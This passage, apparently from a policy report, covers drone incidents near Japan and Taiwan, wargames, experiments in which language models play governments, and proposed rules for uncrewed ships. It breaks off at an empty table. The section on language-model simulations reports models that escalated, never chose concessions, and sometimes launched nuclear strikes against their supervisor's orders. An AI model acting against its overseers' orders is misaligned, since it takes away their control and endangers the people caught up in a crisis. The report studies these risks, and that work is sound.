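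The two governments also disagreed about whether China had given notice. Japan conceded that one of its ships had received a short radio message from a Chinese ship announcing that flight training was about to start. But the message did not include the location of the training or the number of aircraft, and the Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) said China had issued no formal notice to pilots or shipping.

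Some reports say China ignored a hotline call after the December radar incident. That is plausible, but the statements cited here do not establish that Japan made a call that evening. Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025) cites sources as saying the line did not appear to be working. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, declined to say whether anyone had used it, according to Newsday. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* predates the radar incident. It quotes Japanese officials who said Beijing had not responded to requests for talks after earlier incidents, including close passes by Chinese fighters. The only use of the hotline Tokyo had disclosed was a first call between the two defence ministers in May 2023.

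Defence Blog also reports that, at Beijing's insistence, the hotline agreement allows up to 48 hours before a conversation has to begin. Two hours passed between the first and second uses of radar, which is enough time for a phone call. Under a 48-hour rule, China could have waited until Monday afternoon to answer a request made at 16:35 on Saturday.

### Pebbles, flares and live rounds at Kinmen

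Kinmen is a group of islands that Taiwan holds a few kilometres from the Chinese city of Xiamen. In August 2022 Chinese civilians flew shop-bought drones over its military posts and put the videos online. One video showed a soldier throwing pebbles at the drone. He knew that he had no authority to shoot, according to Saunders and Lih (2026), in *Investigation*. Taiwan changed that within days, and said so publicly:

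- **28 August:** The Kinmen Defense Command announced that it would shoot down drones that ignored warnings, Wu and Hetherington (2022) reported.
- **29 August:** Troops fired flares at a drone flying about 30 metres up, some 200 metres from Shiyu islet. It flew off towards Xiamen.
- **30 August:** Drones hovered over three islets. Troops fired flares and then, when one drone came back, a live round, according to The China Project's *Taiwan fired warning shots at three Chinese drones over Kinmen*.
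- **1 September:** A drone entered the airspace over Shiyu's restricted waters at 12:03. It ignored warnings, and troops shot it down into the sea at around 12:30.

The command's spokesman, Chang Jung-shun, told the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS that the procedure is to fire warning flares, report the drone, drive it away and, as a last resort, shoot it down. On 1 September the procedure took nearly half an hour, so the soldiers had time to telephone their headquarters.

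Saunders and Lih write that the harassment quickly stopped. The published threat probably helped, since a hobbyist who wants a popular video does not want to lose his drone. It was also an easy case. The operators were civilians, so the Chinese military had lost nothing, and the wreckage was in the sea.

Taiwan then tried to buy a system that would run around the clock, detect drones as they left the Chinese coast and disable them before they could film anything. It ended one contract in November 2023, after spending at least NT$22 million (about $700,000) of research money. Equipment under a second contract failed acceptance tests for more than two years. In July 2026 the defence ministry said it intended to cancel that contract too and give the troops hand-held jamming guns, which still require a soldier to choose a target.

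### Seven minutes over Pratas

On 17 January 2026 a Chinese military surveillance drone flew over Pratas, a remote outpost where Chinese and Taiwanese coast guards would face each other that June. Taiwan's defence ministry said the drone was approaching at 5:41 and was in the islands' airspace by 5:44, flying above the effective range of their air defences (Taipei Times, 2026). The ministry alerted the garrison and broadcast a warning on an international radio channel, and the drone left at 5:48. Arab News' *Taiwan says Chinese drone made 'provocative' flight over South China Sea island* (2026) reports that the drone was in the airspace for eight minutes, not four.

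The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, thought the flight was possibly the first confirmed Chinese military violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades. Citing an unnamed official, it identified the aircraft as a WZ-7, a large high-altitude drone. Yang reported that the Chinese command responsible described the flight as routine training around "China's Dongsha Island" (Pratas) and called it "completely legitimate and lawful".

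The garrison could not hit the drone, so nobody had to decide whether to try. The warning may have had no effect, because a drone that was only crossing the islands would have left at about the same time anyway. Pressure on Pratas continued by sea, where the coast guard stand-off on 5 June was the second in a fortnight (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan, China coast guards in renewed standoff near Pratas*).

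### Who may fire

| Rule | Against what | Warnings first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2013 plan | Foreign drones in Japanese airspace | Warnings to leave | The prime minister approved the plan; reports did not say who would order a shot |
| Japan, since February 2023 | Balloons and drones in Japanese airspace that endanger air traffic, or people and property below | Steps to make the aircraft land or leave | The defence minister, through the forces on airspace duty |
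| Taiwan, Kinmen, 2022 | Civilian drones over restricted waters | Flares, a report to headquarters, an attempt to drive the drone off | Troops on the islet, under a standing procedure |
| Taiwan, Pratas, 2026 | A Chinese military drone | Radio broadcast; garrison on alert | The ministry cited its contingency regulations but gave no threshold for firing |

The early steps in these procedures are good candidates for automation. Software can detect a drone, track it, record the flight, alert the garrison and start broadcasting a warning within seconds. At Pratas, three minutes passed between the drone's approach and its entry, so automating these steps would have left more time for a reply. The recording would also help settle disputes such as whether the drone stayed for four minutes or eight.

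Classifying a drone is harder. A radar can distinguish a WZ-7 from a toy by its size and height, but no sensor on Kinmen can show whether a student or a soldier is flying a shop-bought drone. In 2013, Japan did not know on the day of the flight which country had sent the aircraft.

Jamming comes in between. A consumer drone that loses its signal will usually land or fly home, so a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers the 5 km from the Chinese coast to Lieyu, one of Kinmen's islands, in about five and a half minutes, and a few soldiers could not deal with twenty arriving together. Letting software do the jamming would be reasonable there. But someone in government should first decide how far from the Chinese shore the jamming may start, because a system that disables drones as they leave the coast could be interfering with aircraft over Chinese waters.

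Firing on a military aircraft should remain a political decision, because Beijing has said it might treat the shot as an act of war. A government has to judge whether Beijing means that on the day in question, which better sensors would not show.

### Publish the rules or keep them vague?

Kinmen is the best evidence here for publishing the rules for responding to drones. Taiwan announced what it would do, carried it out in stages over five days, and the flights stopped. Anyone in Xiamen who had read the announcement knew what a flare meant. Secret rules would have preserved the soldiers' freedom to act, but drone owners would have had no reason to stay away until one of them lost a drone.

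One objection to publishing a limit is that a rival can fly up to it. If Japan announced that it would fire on any drone within 5 km of the Senkakus, Chinese operators could patrol at 6 km every day. A published threat can also draw a public counter-threat, as Tokyo found in 2013, and both governments then look weak if they hold back. The defender must also be able to enforce the rule. A promise to shoot down any drone over Pratas would have embarrassed Taiwan on 17 January.

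If the limit is vague, though, a rival may send drones to find it. The Institute for the Study of War thinks one purpose of the incursions is to test Taiwan's response.

Vague orders can also make a state's own crews more dangerous. In *J-15 レーダー照射事案にみる中国軍の組織文化*, 相田 (2025), a former fighter pilot at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, argues that this helps to explain the radar incident. He thinks it unlikely that a pilot used an aiming radar on his own initiative, since doing so reveals valuable information about the radar, and equally unlikely that Xi Jinping ordered it. Someone ranked between them probably made the decision. Chinese naval pilots may answer to a fleet, an air arm and a regional command at once, which makes it hard to write clear rules of engagement. In his view, past cases teach pilots that the military rewards boldness and rarely punishes dangerous flying.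 Much of this is inference by an outsider who works for a rival state, but it fits the long record of risky Chinese intercepts. His argument is a good reason to give crews precise orders, whether or not the rival can read them.

A defender could reasonably publish more about small drones than about military ones. For a quadcopter, the government can publish the full Kinmen sequence, including the shot at the end, because the worst likely result is a broken drone. For a military drone, it could publish the warnings it will give and say that only the minister can order fire, without announcing a distance. A minister woken at 5:41 is unlikely to decide by 5:48, so in practice this means letting the first flight go. That is a small loss if the drone is only taking photographs, and it gives the government time to decide how to respond to the next one.

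## Wargames and AI simulations of crises

The drone over Kinmen was shot down nearly half an hour after it arrived. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, worries about confrontations in which people have less time to react. No one has documented two automated systems fighting at sea, so ideas about what they would do come from an analogy with the stock market, from wargames and, more recently, from experiments in which language models play governments.

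### The flash-war argument

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs were reacting to each other faster than people could follow. Regulators found that in one 14-second stretch, high-speed trading firms traded more than 27,000 futures contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Prices steadied after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

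In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre argued that opposing military systems could set off a "flash war" in much the same way. Stock markets now have circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but he pointed out that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He raised the danger again in a December 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania wants armed forces to build their own circuit breakers.

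A small model shows what speed adds. Suppose each side answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it received. Neither side has to want a bigger fight, because one that overestimates the blow by 20% and replies in proportion will do exactly this. If the first shot has a force of 1, the force after n exchanges is

1.2ⁿ

which comes to about 6.2 after ten exchanges. At one exchange a day this takes ten days, and the governments can spend most of that time talking. At one exchange every 30 seconds it takes five minutes. The force grows about sixfold either way, but in the fast version it doubles in under two minutes, when headquarters may not yet have heard about the first shot.

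The ratio of each response to the force received matters as much as the speed. If each side answered with 0.8 times the force it received, ten responses would shrink the force to about a tenth, and faster systems would only end the fight sooner. Restraint on one side can be enough to reduce the force. If one side answers with 1.2 times the force it receives and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of responses reduces the force by 4%.

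Armed forces can also set limits that no market has, because a navy commands all its own boats, while nobody commands all the traders in a market. A navy can load a boat with only a few rounds, or require an officer's order for a second shot. If one side's software in the model may never use more than twice the force of the first shot, the other side never receives more than 2 and never answers with more than 2.4. The growth therefore stops even though the rival accepted no limit. But once the limited side reaches its limit, it receives more force than it uses in every exchange, and its commander will be tempted to lift the limit.

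An incident also becomes a war only if leaders choose to fight. The Vincennes shootdown did not lead to war. Five minutes of automated fire might sink several ships, but someone would still have to order any air strikes in response. A "flash war" would therefore probably start as a very bad incident, though leaders would have to respond with many people dead and little idea who fired first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" about how far military AI will transform deterrence, especially among people who work in AI.

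### RAND's wargame

RAND tried out some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players took the parts of China and of the United States and its allies, in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of AI systems and uncrewed craft. A 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", the AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it.
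2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkakus with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China just watched.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank a Japanese cargo ship that had no crew.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.
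6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets near the Senkakus. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves are clearer evidence of confusion about intent. Players who had lost patience sank the submarine deliberately. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article attributes the escalation partly to the Americans' failure to understand what China's AI was trying to do, and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed craft. That barrier was also low in Lin-Greenberg's wargames.

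Players also switched their machines to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. The missile defences at the Senkakus show the weakness of this method, because a rival cannot see a software setting from outside. It has to be told about the setting and believe what it is told. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. If both findings are right, Manila might accept American drones in place of American sailors at Second Thomas Shoal without feeling abandoned, but the drones might deter Beijing less.

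RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the craft in the field are uncrewed, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the allies' caution also made them passive, and China mostly chose when to escalate.

### What one game can prove

RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can't support much stronger conclusions. One major clash in one game is statistically compatible with a true chance of such a clash anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. No comparison group played the same crisis without AI, so the game cannot show that the machines made the outcome worse.

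People can escalate a crisis without AI systems. The Long Term Strategy Group (2014) ran an amphibious warfare game that began with China seizing two Japanese islands at night. The American side was reluctant to fight at first, but committed fully after China launched missiles.

An article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames that researchers repeat many times, controlling what changes between runs. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games of roughly this kind from early 2023. CSIS randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategy. The players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools much as before. This is some evidence against the idea that a rival's AI will frighten governments into rash decisions, but games like these could easily miss a small effect, and the result does not show what the AI itself would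 do.

### Chinese writing on the risk

The players in RAND's wargame imagined a China that let an AI direct its destroyers. Some Chinese scholars sound more wary of giving machines that much control. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed Scharre's book *Army of None* in 2019. They said its central question was whether people should let machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, and wrote that the effect of autonomous weapons on strategic stability was attracting wide attention. They thought Scharre's position had its limits but recommended the book as a useful reference.

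Sun Chenghao is similarly wary. He doubts that anyone can yet calculate the odds of an AI-driven crisis, which is also a reason not to read too much into wargames. But scholars like Sun do not develop the navy's software, and the Chinese design for robotic island defences is much less cautious.

### After the AI weapon misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment to a grey-zone incident. In it, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams to advise the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. Each team first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The experts then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the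 militia.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither had a detectable effect on the experts' recommendations. This is a little worrying, since a weapon's reliability should affect when it may fire. China's reaction to the accident did make a difference. Although the American side had caused the casualties, about 65% of the teams that had been restrained in the first move were aggressive in the second, as were 94% of the teams that had already been aggressive.

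Three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the same game, with each model simulating whole teams of experts. Each played 80 games in each version of the experiment. The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 possible actions:

| Model | Actions with no significant difference from the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 |

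The oldest and weakest model came closest to the experts, which is a reason not to treat the number of matches as a measure of good judgement. The comparison included only 48 human teams, so it could also have missed some real differences. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

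GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model, so an officer who asked one of them to argue like a cautious diplomat might have got much the same advice in different words. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony".

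### Language models as governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this kind of experiment but is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each simulation, a single model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

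Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's choices in that scenario, none of GPT-4's, and about 7% of those made by the version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

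Later models were not clearly better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 more recent models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some cases models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

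Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two simple changes: lowering the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and altering the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
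|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The added instructions were under 50 words. The one about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. One small model is thin evidence for that conclusion, and even with the best instruction, the simulated countries ended the two weeks with some escalation. If a sentence or two can reduce escalation this much, a badly worded briefing might also increase it.

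Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, give another reason for doubt. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for advice on a version of the Taiwan Strait crisis, and had them answer in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They drew 20 answers at a time and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models gave substantially different advice when asked the same question again. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that randomness, but it can make advice look more reliable than it is, because rewording the question without changing its meaning could still alter the advice. For most of the models, rewording could alter it by more than the randomness had.

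### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, three much newer models. Their makers have since released stronger ones. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne recorded how far each model escalated.

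| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself, so the 7% for Gemini is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents that Payne had built into the game. The program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more escalatory one and notified only that leader's side. In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", which the program changed to all-out war.

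Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the rival saw only the action, not that it was accidental. According to one model's output, its accidental escalation might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A real government told that a rival's software caused an escalation would also have to consider that the accident might be cover for a deliberate act.

No model chose any of the eight available options for making concessions in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all actions. Threats also worked poorly. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

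GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. The deadline set a known last turn, when being behind meant a final loss. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not show the effect of machine speed. Payne also notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

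GPT-5.2's defeats also show that a cautious model is not necessarily safe, because its opponents learned that they could push it. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI and a group of people each played the American National Security Council in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The people declined to defend Kinmen and Matsu, another group of islands held by Taiwan, but they escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down against the people but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI. Two outcomes could easily be due to chance, but they are a reason not to judge a model by its escalation score alone. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their score does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

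### Guns and advisers

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a ship's fire-control software would start a fight. The language models read a clear written account of the crisis and chose policies for a whole country. Fire-control software tracks objects, predicts where they will go and applies rules that officers have set, without considering its country's reputation. Its likely mistakes are misidentifications like the Patriot system's in 2003. To learn how a patrol boat's gun would behave near a reef, a navy would have to test the actual software on cluttered radar data and video of trawlers, and count how often it picked the wrong target.

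The games are also poor evidence about human leaders. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a game between language models yields data on language models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgement. They think the models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but researchers would have to train models on different texts to test it.

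The experiments are much better evidence about AI advice. Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a staff officer could still ask a language model for options after a collision at Scarborough Shoal. The officer would normally see only one answer and wouldn't know that a slightly different question might have produced another. If the briefing said that Manila had until midnight to respond, the deadline itself might make the advice more aggressive. An officer with strong automation bias would be unlikely to notice either problem.

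In a crisis that allows hours for a decision, the staff could take some precautions that need only a few minutes. They could put the question to several models in several wordings, with and without the deadline, and show the commander how far the answers differ. They could also ask directly for options that involve a concession, such as withdrawing a ship or apologising for an accident, since Payne's models never chose one on their own. A captain with three minutes before a drone arrives would do better to rely on orders tested in advance.

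## Proposed rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

Orders tested in advance work better if the other vessel has compatible orders. INCSEA and the Pacific codes gave crewed ships and aircraft compatible orders, but they offer little for uncrewed craft, and few people have tried to fill the gap. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that funded some of this work, describes a workshop at CNAS. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it.

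### What the existing rules leave out

In War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, sets out the gaps in existing rules. The definitions in the 2014 US-China memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum discourages commanders from shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but not from blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. The 2015 annex on aircraft gives little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should avoid each other. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) does not count uncrewed vessels as warships and provides no way to communicate with them.

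The international collision regulations require every vessel, including drones, to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Read literally, this requires a person on board, though a more generous reading would accept cameras, microphones and radar monitored by software or an operator ashore. Shugart wants amendments that settle such questions, including which lights and sounds an uncrewed vessel should use and what its remote operator is responsible for. Without them, a government whose cutter hits a drone can argue that the drone was breaking the rules just by being there.

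It is also unclear whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries the state's markings, is commanded by a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. A drone meets the last condition only if its operators ashore count as a crew. Warship status matters because other states may not board or seize a warship on the high seas. But UNCLOS gives the same immunity to any ship that a government uses only for non-commercial service, so a navy's drone can be immune without being a warship.

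An uncrewed craft at sea has to be a ship to have sovereign immunity under UNCLOS, which is hard to argue for an underwater glider that two people can lift. The Pentagon nevertheless called the glider that China took in 2016 a "sovereign immune vessel". Being a vessel under the collision regulations would not settle whether a craft is a ship under UNCLOS. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) points out that the two are distinct agreements with different purposes.

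The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also asks whether the right of self-defence covers a warship with nobody aboard, and whether its government can claim that right after an attack that killed no one. It expects states to settle both questions through practice, as they did with the status of submarines a century ago. It worries that countries with few drones, such as Vietnam and Malaysia, may contest the legality of uncrewed warships because they have no other way to counter them.

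### The new code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In early 2024 it still planned to have the binding version in force in 2028.

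The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It covers almost none of the vessels that patrol disputed reefs, because coast guard ships are government ships and militia trawlers are not cargo ships.

Navies could still borrow from the code. Under it, each ship has a defined set of conditions in which it can operate safely. If the ship leaves those conditions, for instance by losing its connection, it should enter a "fallback state", a safe condition chosen and tested in advance. A human master, who may be ashore, remains responsible throughout and should be able to intervene. The ship should also notify its own crew and remote operators when this happens, but the provision does not mention nearby ships, whose captains may need to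 know most urgently.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) analyses an advanced draft of the code and doubts that any function can be fully autonomous if a person must always oversee it. She also points out that an autonomous ship passing through a state's territorial waters might gather information unintentionally and so lose its right of innocent passage. A patrol drone gathers information on purpose, so a coastal state would have a stronger case against it.

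### An incidents agreement for machines

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their CNAS paper on AI and stability. They modelled it on INCSEA and on prize law, which began in the 12th century and governed what warships and privateers could do to other ships in wartime. Prize law set out which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to mark themselves, when he could seize cargo and how he had to protect the crew. Captains had to act without instructions from home, and Horowitz and Scharre think autonomous craft pose a similar problem.

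Horowitz and Scharre offered their agreement as an idea for study and did not recommend adopting it. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other forces, mainly in the air and at sea. States would also share information about deployments to disputed areas and consult each other after incidents, perhaps by hotline. The rules would need to be in writing but not necessarily legally binding. Any state could join, though Horowitz and Scharre mainly had the United States and China in mind. They cite Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel who in 2020 recommended confidence-building measures (steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival) for military AI, with INCSEA as his example.

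The most useful proposal is that the rules should cover behaviour that outsiders can see. A passing ship can use radar to check whether a rival's drone kept its distance, but it cannot read the drone's program.

They also want rules that a state would harm itself by breaking, and suggest, for example, a "shoot-second posture", in which each state announces that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on. If every craft complied, none would start a fight. But each craft would have to judge correctly whether it had been fired on, and in the Tonkin Gulf, American destroyers wrongly believed for two hours that they were under attack. The rule also doesn't cover ramming, boarding or towing, which are more common than gunfire at disputed reefs.

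Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that rules fail when obeying them brings too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, prize law in effect required a submarine to surface before dealing with a merchant ship, and surfacing exposed it to attack. Submarines soon began sinking ships without warning. A rule that regularly caused a navy to lose drones would probably not last either.

### Shugart's proposals

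In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart proposes measures for the United States and China, the simplest of which is to extend the 2014 memorandum, its air annex and CUES to uncrewed craft. The two governments can already add annexes to the memorandum by mutual consent, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). With that extension, the memorandum's rule against boarding or salvaging the other side's vessels would clearly cover a case like the glider, and a new provision would protect drones' sensors and control links.

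A rival could exploit that protection by flying a drone over a garrison and protesting when the garrison jammed it. Jamming is often the mildest way to stop a drone, so the provision would need an exception for craft very close to the other side's ships or posts. Shugart would also let either side suspend the measures at any time. A government could suspend them just before a planned confrontation, although this would give its rival some warning.

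Standard signals would include radio frequencies on which an uncrewed craft, or its operator, could answer a crewed ship. An answer might prevent the reaction in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, where players mostly assumed that a silent drone had come on purpose. But a drone could broadcast a reassuring message while preparing to attack, or give a false identity. A new ship-tracking system, which the IMO expects to bring into its rules in 2028, adds authentication, which should make false identities harder to use. Navies may often switch the system off, though, because a surveillance drone that reliably identifies itself is easy to follow.

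Horowitz and Scharre also considered markings that show how autonomous a craft is. These seem less promising, because operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do, and a rival who could see only a coloured light would know even less.

Shugart's signal for loss of control would show that a craft has "gone rogue" and no longer obeys its operator. The collision regulations already include a similar signal. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. The new signal would make a captain less likely to mistake a stray drone for an attack, but it would also give a rival an excuse for deliberately sending one into someone else's waters. It should therefore not protect a craft that can still steer and keeps coming. Even honest use of the signal has a drawback, because it reveals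 to everyone nearby that the owner cannot stop them from taking the craft.

Uncrewed craft could operate in exclusion zones only if they were unarmed. Neither government is likely to accept permanent zones, so Shugart suggests that one or both militaries announce zones when tension rises. A zone would reduce the chance that a software error kills someone, but a rival could still hide explosives inside a hull or ram with an unarmed boat. The side with more crewed ships would also give up very little. At Scarborough Shoal that side is China, so a zone there would deprive Manila of a cheap way to narrow China's advantage.

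A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft matters less in a confrontation at a reef. It would keep warheads off craft that might lose their link or be seized. But CNAS lists nuclear payloads among the things outsiders cannot readily verify, so a rival could cheat. An expert interviewed for the study also said the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which vessels carry nuclear weapons. The ban is the only measure that Shugart would not let either side suspend.

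Shugart would start with a unilateral declaration by the United States, alongside similar steps by allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, and negotiate with China afterwards. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the tabletop exercise behind this advice, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China and both sides used large numbers of drones. The participants concluded that the rules were worth adopting even if China refused them or cheated. Caution by one side lowers the risk of an accident even when the other side is reckless. Shugart also argues that the United States would be giving up little, because it would probably program its craft this way anyway.

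The comparison with road rules works for accidents, but some operators in the South China Sea are deliberately trying to force others out of the way. A rival that knows a drone will always give way can push it off its patrol route. CNAS also notes that a rival may provoke a drone just to study its reactions, and published rules would reveal some of those reactions in advance. Shugart himself expects that governments may set the measures aside in a major crisis, when both sides might want to use drones for a show of force without loss of life.

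### What an operator can do alone

A navy can program several limits into its own craft without anyone's agreement:

- **Lost link.** The craft waits a set number of seconds for the connection to return. It then stops, circles or withdraws, and does not continue its patrol. Stopping is the easiest behaviour for a nearby crew to understand, but a stopped boat may drift onto the reef.
- **Geographic limits.** The software keeps the craft out of chosen areas. A rival can jam satellite navigation, and after an hour without it an unmeasured 2-knot current would put the boat 2 nautical miles from its estimated position. The limit needs at least that much margin.
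- **Weapons held by default.** The gun stays locked until an operator sends a command, and locks again if the link drops. A rival can therefore disarm the boat by jamming it. On a peacetime patrol, that is a reasonable price, since the worst result is the loss of a boat.
- **A person's approval before firing.** An officer approves each target, which requires a working link and enough time to look at it. The officer should see the camera picture as well as the software's label, to reduce automation bias.
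- **Recorded logs.** The IMO code calls for at least 30 days of data, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. Navies should keep it longer, given that Beijing took almost a year to acknowledge the deaths from the 2025 collision.

A log helps only if the other side believes it. On the day of an incident, a navy could send a neutral party a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log. The navy could keep the log secret and still show months later that nobody had altered it since that day. The fingerprint would not prove that the sensors were right.

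### A lost link near a cutter

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun is heading towards a rival's stationary cutter at 15 knots, and its link fails when it is 2 nautical miles away. It would reach the cutter in eight minutes. The cutter's captain wants to keep it at least half a mile away, and it would come within that distance in six minutes. In the table, the boat without the rules stays on its last course, while the boat with the rules follows the limits above and both governments have agreed on signals.

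| Time after failure | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
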